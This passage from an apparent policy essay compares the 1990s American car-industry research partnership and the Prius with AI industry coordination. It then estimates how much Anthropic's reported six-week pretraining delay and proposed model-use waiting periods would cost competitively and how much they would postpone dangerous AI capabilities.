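Some people credit the partnership with causing this. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, described a "boomerang effect", in which the American programme alarmed foreign carmakers, whose progress then put pressure on Detroit. The partnership can hardly explain why Toyota started the project that became the Prius, because that project began in September 1993, the same month as Clinton's announcement. But it could have influenced the later decision to build a hybrid. Toyota's engineers were at first aiming for a 50% improvement in fuel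 economy, probably with a conventional engine. In late 1994, when Toyota had known about the American target for a year, an executive told them to double fuel economy instead, which made a hybrid necessary.

Toyota had other reasons to be ambitious. It was worried about fuel prices and pollution, and it already had engineers working on hybrids. It also wanted to look environmentally responsible, and launching the Prius in the same month as the Kyoto climate conference helped with that. The partnership may have made Toyota more ambitious, but Toyota might well have built the Prius without it.

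The partnership's joint research did little to make the three member companies compete on efficiency. They had to build prototypes but had no duty to use the results or sell anything. During the same years, Congress stopped regulators from raising fuel-economy standards, petrol was cheap, and large sport-utility vehicles were very profitable.

An outsider's rush to compete benefited the public in fuel economy, but it could be dangerous in AI. The comparison is imperfect because the partnership worked directly on better cars, whereas the Accord covers only safety. A Chinese developer has little reason to fear American audits, but more reason to fear a programme that pools capability research under a public goal of dominance. The case of the Prius suggests that excluding such a developer would not hold it back.

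### What six weeks cost Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest recent example of a company slowing down on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

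He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks, it would have fallen behind that trend by

14 × 6/52 = 1.6 points

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch's brief of 11 November. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. A loss of 1.6 points would erase about a third of that lead. But on 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. With the two models tied, a loss of 1.6 points would be enough to lose first place, although the release of GPT-6.2 Astra had just closed a gap about three times as large.

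At the recent rate of progress, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back by at most 1.6 points, because its researchers could keep testing ideas on a smaller scale and improving models that had already finished pretraining. When the big run starts in January, Anthropic can apply what they learned. The setback would be larger if the delay lasted longer than six weeks or if progress had sped up.

The six-week delay gives everyone else much less than six weeks of extra time. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei's description can also be right, since it is about Anthropic's position relative to its rivals rather than when anyone will build something dangerous. The estimate also leaves out the main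 purpose of the delay, which was to make one particular model safer and harder to steal.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If that rule applied throughout the time AI is taking over AI research, Lifland's group estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months. The delay would be no longer because researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might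 gain an extra year or two.

These forecasts depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The ranking is more believable because repeatedly waiting to use new models slows the feedback from better AI to faster research, while delaying a single training run mostly doesn't.

A consortium could change how much ground a company loses from such a delay more easily than how long the delay holds back dangerous capabilities. If all the American frontier developers had put off pretraining by the same six weeks, Anthropic would have lost no ground to OpenAI or Google, though all of them could have lost up to six weeks to Chinese developers. But dangerous capabilities would probably have been delayed by much less than six weeks, because research would have continued at every company. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing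 the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The Accord's signatories have not yet promised to use such tools if someone builds them.
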